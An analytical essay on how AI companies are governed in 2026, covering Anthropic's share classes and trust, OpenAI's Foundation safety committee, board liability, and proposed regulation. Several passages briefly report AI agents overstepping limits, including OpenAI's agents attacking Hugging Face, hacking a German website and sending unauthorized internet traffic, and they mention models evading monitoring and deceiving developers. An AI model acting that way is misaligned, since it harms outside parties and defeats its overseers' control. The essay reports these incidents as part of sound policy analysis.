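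OpenAI suggested measuring perplexity, which describes a model's uncertainty about the next word of a text. If a model gave the three words that came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. Its average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower values are better for both.

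Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's record on this measure in November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Giving competitors that information is a small but real sacrifice, and better evidence of good faith than the promise never to surrender control.

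On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because researchers measure it before reinforcement learning and so miss what a model gains from that stage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

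Kaplan also argued that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening its model. He expects that a limit on this stage alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries more risk of AI acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and says that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

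His reply could be a way to delay an agreement, since four measures are harder to negotiate than one. But a company that wanted to escape the limits could more easily have accepted a measure it knew how to cheat.

### "Better us than them"

A person can consistently believe that AI is dangerous and race to build it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is good evidence that he held this view early, because he wrote it privately and before OpenAI existed. But he may also have tailored it to Musk, who was rich and distrusted Google.

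In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic planned to rush to build safe AI before others built the unsafe kind. He says the plan was to make other companies more careful by example, which he calls a race to the top. When new employees say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He still makes the older argument about authoritarian states, writing that they must not build powerful AI first.

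Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster without a newcomer. The newcomer has a one-in-three chance of winning, and its AI would carry a risk of only 10%, but its arrival makes the others hurry, which raises their risk to 23%. The total risk is then 1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 23%, or 18.7%, so the newcomer was right to join. If competition also lowers the newcomer's own safety standards, so that its risk rises from 10% to 15%, the total becomes 20.3% and it should have stayed out. Nobody can measure these risks well enough to tell the two cases apart.

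Nobody can observe what would have happened if an AI company had never existed, so a founder has to rely on judgment to decide whether starting one will make AI safer. Answering yes lets the founder run a famous company and become very rich, and rivals' accidents seem to confirm that answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each founded partly in response to an earlier laboratory. If the leaders of several companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, at most one of them can be right.

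Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. The promise would be more credible if he said what evidence would convince him, because the people who would lose their company also decide whether the evidence is good enough. His claim about setting an example is easier to check. Rivals adopted safety frameworks soon after Anthropic did, which supports the claim, but it is harder to spread a practice that Anthropic later abandons, as it did its pledge to pause.

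### Whether the danger is real

If critics are right that leaders would warn about AI whether or not it was dangerous, the warnings are not evidence for or against the danger. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% before hearing Amodei's warnings should still put it at 10% afterwards.

Events that outsiders can verify are better evidence than a leader's word. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and outside investigators examined what happened. The attack did little economic damage, so Amodei's forecast about the internet still requires a large extrapolation. Other researchers can dispute that extrapolation without discussing his shares.

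The signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement treat whether to trust Anthropic and how dangerous AI is as separate questions. Nate Soares and Guillaume Verdon both distrust the company but disagree almost completely about the danger. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with today's methods. Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Karpf thinks Amodei's fear is genuine and sees that as a reason for the government, not the companies, to set the limits.

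## Who inside the company can overrule its leader?

In most companies, the chief executive decides what to sell, the directors can dismiss the chief executive, and the shareholders elect the directors. Directors and shareholders must both agree to change the company's charter, which sets out these powers. These powers give little protection against a risky release if the shareholders also want it.

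At OpenAI and Anthropic, a body with a public mission has power over who sits on the board. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder can outvote all other shareholders. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, reports to Google's chief executive.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic described five classes of share in its October 2026 prospectus. Investors buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class N shares are worth the same but normally carry no votes, and their holders include Amazon and Google. The other three classes pay nothing and exist only to distribute control:

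- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds a single Class T share. It lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors.
- The seven founders' holding company has the single Class F share, whose 50.1% of the general votes also covers the election of the other three directors.
- Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which let them vote on a few limited matters.

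Founders of technology companies more often keep control through shares with ten votes each. If everyone else has one vote per share, a founder with such shares holds a majority of the votes as long as they own more than about 9% of the company, so a founder who gives away too many shares loses control. By contrast, the Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many shares the founders give away or the company issues, provided that enough founders keep the small minimum holding described earlier.

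Most of the seven founders must agree on how to cast the share's votes. Otherwise, the votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Dario and Daniela Amodei therefore need the support of two of the other five founders.

The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Suppose three remain, each with the minimum 2% of their original ordinary shares. If a majority of the three can decide how to vote the Class F share, two people who together own about 0.06% of Anthropic's shares could cast 50.1% of the votes.

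After the Class F share disappears, ordinary shareholders will choose the three directors that the founders choose now. The trust will still elect the other four. The board will also split into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. A hostile buyer who owned every ordinary share could not elect a majority, and might need three years to replace the three directors that shareholders elect.

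### The fourth seat

The trustees control the board only if all four of their directors side with them. For one of those four seats, the "designated" seat, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trustees' choice and let the employees decide by vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The committee can do the same if the trustees try to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct.

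Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on that committee and so can help decide when to challenge the trust. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board, which allows a founder to serve on the committee.

If the trustees conclude that Dario Amodei should go, their four directors can dismiss him without an employee vote, provided all four agree. If the designated director backs him, the trustees have to replace that director first, and the committee can call an employee vote. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. The founders could certainly keep a sympathetic director in the fourth seat this way, but they could not remove the other three.

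An empty board seat also helps Amodei. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by late October. His departure left three of the trust's directors and three others, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force shortly before the listing, found that the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly along those lines over a release, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote. He could hardly have used it to save his own job, because that would be an obvious conflict.

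The trustees therefore went without a working majority for at least five months, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Their slowness suggests that they did not expect to need the majority soon, though they may just have struggled to find a good candidate.

The founders kept a way to contest the decisive seat, so their decision to let an outside body elect most of the directors is weaker evidence that they did not want control.

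### Changing or ending the trust

When Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, a large enough majority of its stockholders could change the arrangements without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked, because it had not published the details. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the change required, before November 2025, either 75% of certain voting shares or separate majorities of founders' and investors' stock. That entry is machine-compiled, so these details still need to be verified.

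The charter offered no such shortcut by the autumn of 2026. According to loops, turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. The separate trust agreement was still secret then, so it could have contained a power to dissolve the trust. Anthropic published it with its prospectus on 26 October.

For a listed company, Delaware law sets a minimum for changing the charter. To strip the Class T share of its powers, Anthropic would need the agreement of:

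1. The board, where the trust elects four of the seven directors.
2. Shareholders with a majority of the general votes, where the founders hold 50.1%.
3. The holder of the Class T share, because the change would damage the rights of that class.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, under Anthropic's rules, changing the company's structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. The main difference from 2023 is that the founders can now block any change that needs a majority of the general votes. Previously, investors and employees with enough stock could have outvoted them. The trust is therefore safer from investors but more dependent on its relationship with the founders.

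Ordinary shareholders can't easily defend the trust either. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), investors can enforce the trust agreement in court only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them until the case ends. Each founder owns about 1.4% of the company, so few outsiders will come close. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' holding company can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold, but if all of them agreed to ignore a term, it is hard to see who would sue to enforce it.

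### Who decides an Anthropic release

Before each release, a team at Anthropic studies whether the model could help attackers break into computers. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the risk assessment and the plans based on it are good enough. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee the process. Its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

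The risk report needs approval from both the board and the trustees only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. This check is well placed because the argument is so convenient for an ambitious leader. But if management judges whether a report relies heavily on that argument, it could avoid the check by giving other reasons first.

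Outside this situation, the trustees have no clear veto over a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who studied the prospectus, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on such questions. The directors could still order Amodei to wait, as any board could, and replace him if he refused, but they would have to know in time about a release they might want to stop.

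The pre-listing charter required Anthropic to tell the trustees in advance if it planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and they have received reports on models' abilities and safeguards before releases. They also took part in restricting Mythos Preview, one of the company's most important safety decisions. Since Amodei wanted the restriction too, their involvement doesn't show what would have happened if he had disagreed.

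The release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June would be a better test. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had called models of this class too dangerous for the public two months earlier, and that it released this one to everyone just over a week after filing confidentially for its listing. The company said it was confident in its new guardrails, which may well have been true. If the minutes showed that the trustees had seen the evidence for the guardrails and tried to find fault with it, the timing would matter much less.

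### OpenAI's Foundation and its committee

When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. OpenAI confirmed this power in an agreement with California's attorney general, who had been reviewing the reorganization.

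Under the agreement, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

Unless the committee intervenes, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can rewrite the framework on its own, but it can't remove the committee's power as quietly, because it promised California that the committee would have that power.

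In a dispute over one model, the committee has clearer power than Anthropic's trustees because it can block a release directly, while the trustees would have to work through the directors. The committee is also unlikely to make the company less careful, since it can stop a release but can't order one.

OpenAI's weak point is that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. When the structure took effect, nearly all of them did, including Altman. A Foundation director who thought the company's board was failing would often be judging their own work and asking colleagues to remove themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in both roles "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

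OpenAI has partly addressed this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Both can hear what the company's directors hear without having the directors' duties to investors.

The Foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. Each $100 billion added to OpenAI's value is worth $26 billion to the Foundation, which can spend it on good causes. Its directors don't receive the money themselves, but they could sincerely believe that delaying a model would mean less funding for medical research.

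### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Hassabis is the only one of these leaders who reports to another executive. Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule or replace him. Pichai answers to the board of the parent company, Alphabet, where the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes. Councils review the most dangerous models, but they are also part of the company.

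This limits Hassabis's personal ambition more than any of the other structures limits its leader's, but the people above him might want a release sooner than he does. DeepMind's founders saw this problem early. They asked for an ethics board when they sold the company, then spent years negotiating for a legal structure with more independence from Google. Google ended the talks in 2021.

Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chairman of Meta. In 2025 he had about 13% of the shares but about 61% of the votes, close to what he would have if each of his shares carried ten votes and every other share carried one. The directors could legally dismiss him, but he could then elect new directors who would bring him back.

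Musk's position at SpaceX is similar. Before SpaceX absorbed xAI, he reportedly held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes. A leader with enough votes can change a company's rules as well as its directors. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

| Company | Who decides a release | Who can stop it | Who can dismiss the leader | Who can change these rules |
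|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, and the trustees if the case relies heavily on what rivals do | The board, with four of seven directors from the trust | Board, founders and trustees together |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or someone he designates | The Foundation's safety committee | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | OpenAI for its framework, but not for its promises to California |
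| Google DeepMind | Its leaders and Google's | Pichai or Alphabet's board | Pichai | Alphabet's board, with Page and Brin's votes |
| Meta | Zuckerberg and his managers | Zuckerberg | A board that he elects | The board and Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | Musk and his managers | Musk | A board that he elects | The board and Musk |

### The case for founder control

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a passage Reuters saw before publication (carried by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026). We would expect founders to believe this about themselves, but the argument has some substance because ordinary shareholders can force a careful company to become less careful.

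Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Twitter. Even if its directors had thought in 2022 that Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders, because it was so much higher than what their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit charter aims to prevent this by letting directors weigh the public's interest against the price, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

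But permission to refuse doesn't help directors who expect shareholders to replace them for refusing. Votes that investors can't override protect the directors as well as the founders. This protection could matter at Anthropic. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend years asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. The studies of factories also found more injuries at companies under pressure to meet profit forecasts, so shielding a leader from that pressure could make a product safer.

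Investors don't seem to suffer from unequal votes on average. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listing with more than one class of share since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes. Returns also don't measure any harm to people who own no shares.

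### The case against it

Founder control protects whatever the founders want, including what they would be embarrassed to admit. Extra votes make a leader harder to remove, whether that leader is careful or as ambitious as critics allege. Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of leader they have, so they are being asked to trust the founders' motives permanently, on evidence too weak to establish the motives behind even one release.

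A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that the trust might exist to free leaders from shareholders rather than to stop them from chasing profit. The public benefit charter could serve the same purpose, because a leader who answers to both investors and humanity can excuse nearly any decision by citing one or the other. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

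Anthropic's version has an advantage over Meta's because four founders must agree, so no one person can control the vote. This would help against one founder's vanity or sudden grudge, but much less against a belief the whole group shares, such as that humanity is safer if Anthropic leads. The seven founders started the company together because they agreed about such things, and two of them are siblings.

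The power to release a risky model can be separated from the power to stop its release, though both arguments assume that either founders or investors must hold both powers. In an invented example, a founder deciding alone would approve 20% of unsafe releases, and investors deciding alone would approve 50%. If a release needed approval from both, and they judged independently, only 10% of unsafe releases would go ahead. In practice the figure would be higher because they would often make the same mistakes, and each would also block some safe models. Still, the main benefit of the founder's extra votes is that the founder can prevent investors from forcing a release, and that doesn't require letting the founder release a model over an independent body's objection.

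### Would the checks hold?

OpenAI's directors had full legal power over Altman in 2023. They fired him, but he was back within days. People with the legal power to overrule a leader therefore also need information and independence, and the company has to be able to survive their decision.

At every company here, the people who oversee the chief executive depend on management for information. Murati's and Toner's accounts suggest how easily a chief executive can misinform directors who rely on his staff. It helps that Kolter and Christiano attend board meetings, but management may already have decided what to show a board by the time it discusses a model. Anthropic's trustees receive reports from the people whose work they are checking. The trustees wrote the closing commentary in the company's public benefit report for 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), so they can speak publicly, but the company publishes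 that report. A trustee who could call the head of a safety team without telling Amodei would learn more than one who waits for a summary.

Anthropic's trustees are more financially independent than anyone else discussed here. They own no shares in the company, which pays them only for their service. The four in office at the time of the listing were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. None of them depends on Anthropic for their reputation. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body meant to ensure good governance in general rather than AI safety. They could probably recognize a misleading presentation about a company's finances sooner than one about a model's behavior.

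The trustees' independence from the founders is less certain. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for a well-paid job at the company has a conflict of interest, even without owning shares. Banning trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave the trust would remove this conflict with little downside.

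Investors would have little legal power to overrule Anthropic's leader. They can't elect a majority of the board, and Amazon has agreed to keep its stake to 12% at most, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. But Rijo also found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so a partner with no vote on the board could still make a long delay very expensive.

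Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic could probably afford one. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If a delay lost a tenth of a quarter's revenue, that would be about $1.7 billion. If Anthropic had also borrowed the full $42 billion in Broadcom's notes, it would owe about $0.9 billion in interest over the 90 days, whether or not it released anything. The two total 2% of its cash, but losing Google's $30 billion would equal 23%. The company has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing over the coming years, so the cost of a pause will depend on when it happens.

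Employees are the greater danger to a board that dismisses a popular leader. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 and prevailed by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and their Class E shares also give them a formal vote in one kind of dispute. Many joined because of the company's reputation for safety, so they might support trustees who gave a convincing reason. But they also own shares, and in the first few days they would hear mostly from managers they know. OpenAI's directors did not have their evidence ready to publish when they acted. Trustees who want to survive a revolt should prepare theirs before dismissing a leader.

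The Foundation has the formal power to dismiss Altman's allies from the board at any time, but it would face the same staff and investors that the directors faced in 2023, with far more money at stake. The safety committee's power to halt a single release is more useful, partly because using it is a less drastic step. Employees who would resign to save their leader are much less likely to resign because a model comes out six weeks late.

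### Which of these powers has anyone used?

Leaders of AI companies have used their power over their companies far more often than anyone has used power over them. OpenAI's old board used its strongest power once and lost. The new committee has not publicly halted a release. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and twice pause training in 2026, but the company's own managers explained those decisions. Anthropic's trustees have elected directors and took part in restricting Mythos Preview, but they are not publicly known to have removed a director or blocked a release against Amodei's wishes. Zuckerberg regularly uses his votes to defeat shareholders' proposals for equal voting rights.

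The power to overrule a chief executive can work without being used, because a chief executive who expects a refusal may never ask. Suppose a committee willing to oppose its chief executive would halt one release in 20, and a submissive one would never halt any. The willing committee would still have about a 60% chance of halting none of the first ten releases. After ten releases without a halt, someone who began with even odds between the two should lower the chance that the committee is willing from 50% to about 37%.

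Records of disagreement would reveal more than another year without known disputes. Sharma proposes requiring anyone who overrides a pause to explain why in writing before the release. If OpenAI and Anthropic did this and let someone outside management count the overrides, even a count of zero would be informative, because the directors would know whether anyone had ever asked for a pause.

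## Which outside checks work without knowing a leader's motives?

The directors, trustees and committees who can overrule an AI company's leader mostly depend on the leader's own staff for information. Outsiders can sometimes get it another way. A court can order the company to hand over its records, a regulator can fine it for a false report, and an evaluator working on site can ask the safety team directly.

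Suppose a chief executive tells the directors that safety reviewers have approved three new features when they have approved only one, much as Altman reportedly did with GPT-4 in the winter of 2022. The company then releases all three. The chief executive may have lied to beat a rival, misread an email or assumed that the other approvals were about to arrive. In each case, a good check would expose the false statement or hold back the release without anyone having to decide which explanation was true, as with Thompson's rules for doctors.

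### The directors' duty to look

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Under a 1996 ruling about the health care company Caremark, Delaware directors can be personally liable if they make no real effort to have serious legal risks reported to them, or if they knowingly ignore warnings. Bad judgment alone doesn't make them liable, and for two decades shareholders who sued under this ruling almost always lost.

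*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave them more hope. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report bad news. The directors replied that inspectors visited the factories and that managers often briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court thought this inadequate for a company that made only ice cream. It called food safety "mission critical" and let the case go ahead.

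In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints. After the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe. The judge refused to dismiss the claim, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

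These rulings give directors of AI companies a reason to have safety reviewers report to them in writing. In the invented case, the directors would have seen from such reports that two of the three features lacked approval. Directors who had set up this system would probably not be liable if the chief executive still deceived them, because their duty is only to make an honest effort.

The directors' duty mainly covers the risk that the company will break the law, and courts hesitate to extend it to ordinary business risks. Until recently, few laws dealt with catastrophic harm from AI, so shareholders would have struggled to name one that directors had failed to monitor compliance with. The new state laws on AI safety therefore strengthen the directors' duty too.

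Only shareholders can bring these suits, so a person harmed by a model can't bring one without owning shares. Any damages go to the company. Shareholders must first convince the court that the board can't fairly decide whether to sue its own members. Anyone can now buy a share in Anthropic and sue over later misconduct, but at OpenAI only existing owners can sue, such as Microsoft, the Foundation and employees with stock. The suits also tend to come after a disaster. If the two unapproved features had proved harmless, shareholders would have had little to sue over.

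Public benefit status adds little as an outside check. Delaware lets shareholders sue if directors fail to balance profit against the company's public purpose, but only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors owe the public no enforceable duty, and courts generally accept any reasonable balance struck by informed directors without a conflict of interest. Investors with $2 million at stake are more likely to complain about too much caution than too little.

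### Attorneys general

A state attorney general can sue a company without owning shares in it. California's attorney general supervises charities, which gave him the leverage to set conditions when OpenAI reorganized, including that its safety committee have the power to halt a release. Whether OpenAI meets those conditions does not depend on Altman's motives. If it broke one, the attorney general could demand documents, question witnesses under oath and ask a court to enforce the agreement.

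But an attorney general has to suspect something before investigating, and a false statement in a board meeting gives outsiders no sign that anything is wrong. Powers over charities also don't apply to Anthropic in the same way, because it was never a nonprofit.

Consumer protection law applies to every company. In October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, modeling their case on New Mexico's against Meta, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). If the company in the invented case had advertised that its reviewers approved every feature, a state could sue over the advertisement. Most attorneys general are elected, and many later run for governor, so their own ambitions may influence whom they sue.

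### Published frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks, in the United States and abroad.

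SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how well a company is following its framework. It excuses statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so it matters whether the chief executive believed the features had approval, but not why he wanted to release them. A remark to the company's own directors may not count as a statement by the company. The law would apply more clearly if the company repeated the falsehood in its published report.

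The law's maximum fine is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter revenue rate. The fine therefore matters less than the lawsuits and bad publicity that might follow it.

Many worrying events also fall outside the duty to report. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally define a critical safety incident by actual harm, such as death or injury, though they also cover some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hacked a German website in May and that company officials kept the incident quiet for weeks after learning of it. Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI may not have had to report it.

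The European Union's rules for general-purpose models are tougher. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and fine companies for breaking the main rules or giving misleading answers. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's recent revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. But it would usually act after a release, and it could catch the false approval only if it asked the right question.

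### Employees who know

In the invented case, the safety reviewers know that they approved only one feature. SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and to share the reports at least every three months with all directors except those accused in them. A reviewer's report could expose the false statement even if the chief executive controlled everything else the board saw, though perhaps months after the release.

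The law also forbids retaliation against employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. If such an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Discrimination law has a similar rule, the same-decision defense, with a lower standard of proof. Putting this burden on the company helps because the company holds most of the evidence about its own reasons.

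The protection covers only reports of violations of the law and of substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who exposed a false approval of a moderately dangerous feature might not be protected.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, and one of them said it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. A former employee's account alone doesn't prove that, but the same legal test for whistleblower protection would work whether OpenAI's leaders wanted power, feared embarrassment or had a genuine complaint about the three. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI criticized the July version of a federal bill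 for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### Could an outsider block a release?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most capable models, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

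| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who could block a release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Nobody |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force, with fines since August 2026 | The European Commission, within the EU and usually after release |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | The government, if it finds a model dangerous |
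| MONITOR Act | Proposed | The regulator, whose approval every advanced model would need |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |

The MONITOR Act would require a license for the two unapproved features, whatever the chief executive had told the board. Independent organizations would test the model, and the developer could not release it until the regulator agreed. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even employees used them. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent testers, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so the government would have less basis for judging a model whose safety was in doubt.

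Hashim and his colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from one of its sponsors, calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could go further.

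California may do so sooner. In November, a report commissioned by its governor recommended giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns and put independent monitors in AI laboratories. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on this with the legislature from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

The White House already intervenes without a new law. It has asked for staggered releases and set a deadline of 31 December for the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that President Trump had endorsed a voluntary system, but his officials then told companies that reporting security incidents "is not optional". Pressure like this can work quickly, but companies can't easily predict or challenge it, and the next administration may drop it.

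### Evaluators with a desk, supervisors with a veto

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An evaluator with that access could find out in minutes which features the safety reviewers had approved by asking them. It is less clear what the evaluator could do about any problem they found.

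Amodei compared the plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) reply in *Who Can Say No?* that it lacks what makes bank supervision work. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders that, for example, freeze a product or forbid a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI company that had said who outside the company could stop any of its actions.

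One proposal is that every important decision have a named owner and a written record, made before anyone acts on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Someone would add the result later. The public would see a summary, while the supervisor would see the full record, including the objectors' names.

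The supervisor would lead an independent team inside the company. All participating labs would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named executive, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could stop training runs above a set size, releases above a set level of capability, and the operation of AI agents outside a closed test environment.

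Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that companies publish two times for each new generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review it had defined in advance. Suppose a company finishes a model every 12 weeks and one team needs 16 weeks to check each. After 48 weeks, the company has built four models, but the team has finished checking only two. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished work review debt. This kind of lag has already occurred at OpenAI, where engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorized internet traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July.

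The two times do not measure safety, because a review's length does not determine its quality. Companies would therefore also publish a rule specifying which checks they must finish before taking the next step.

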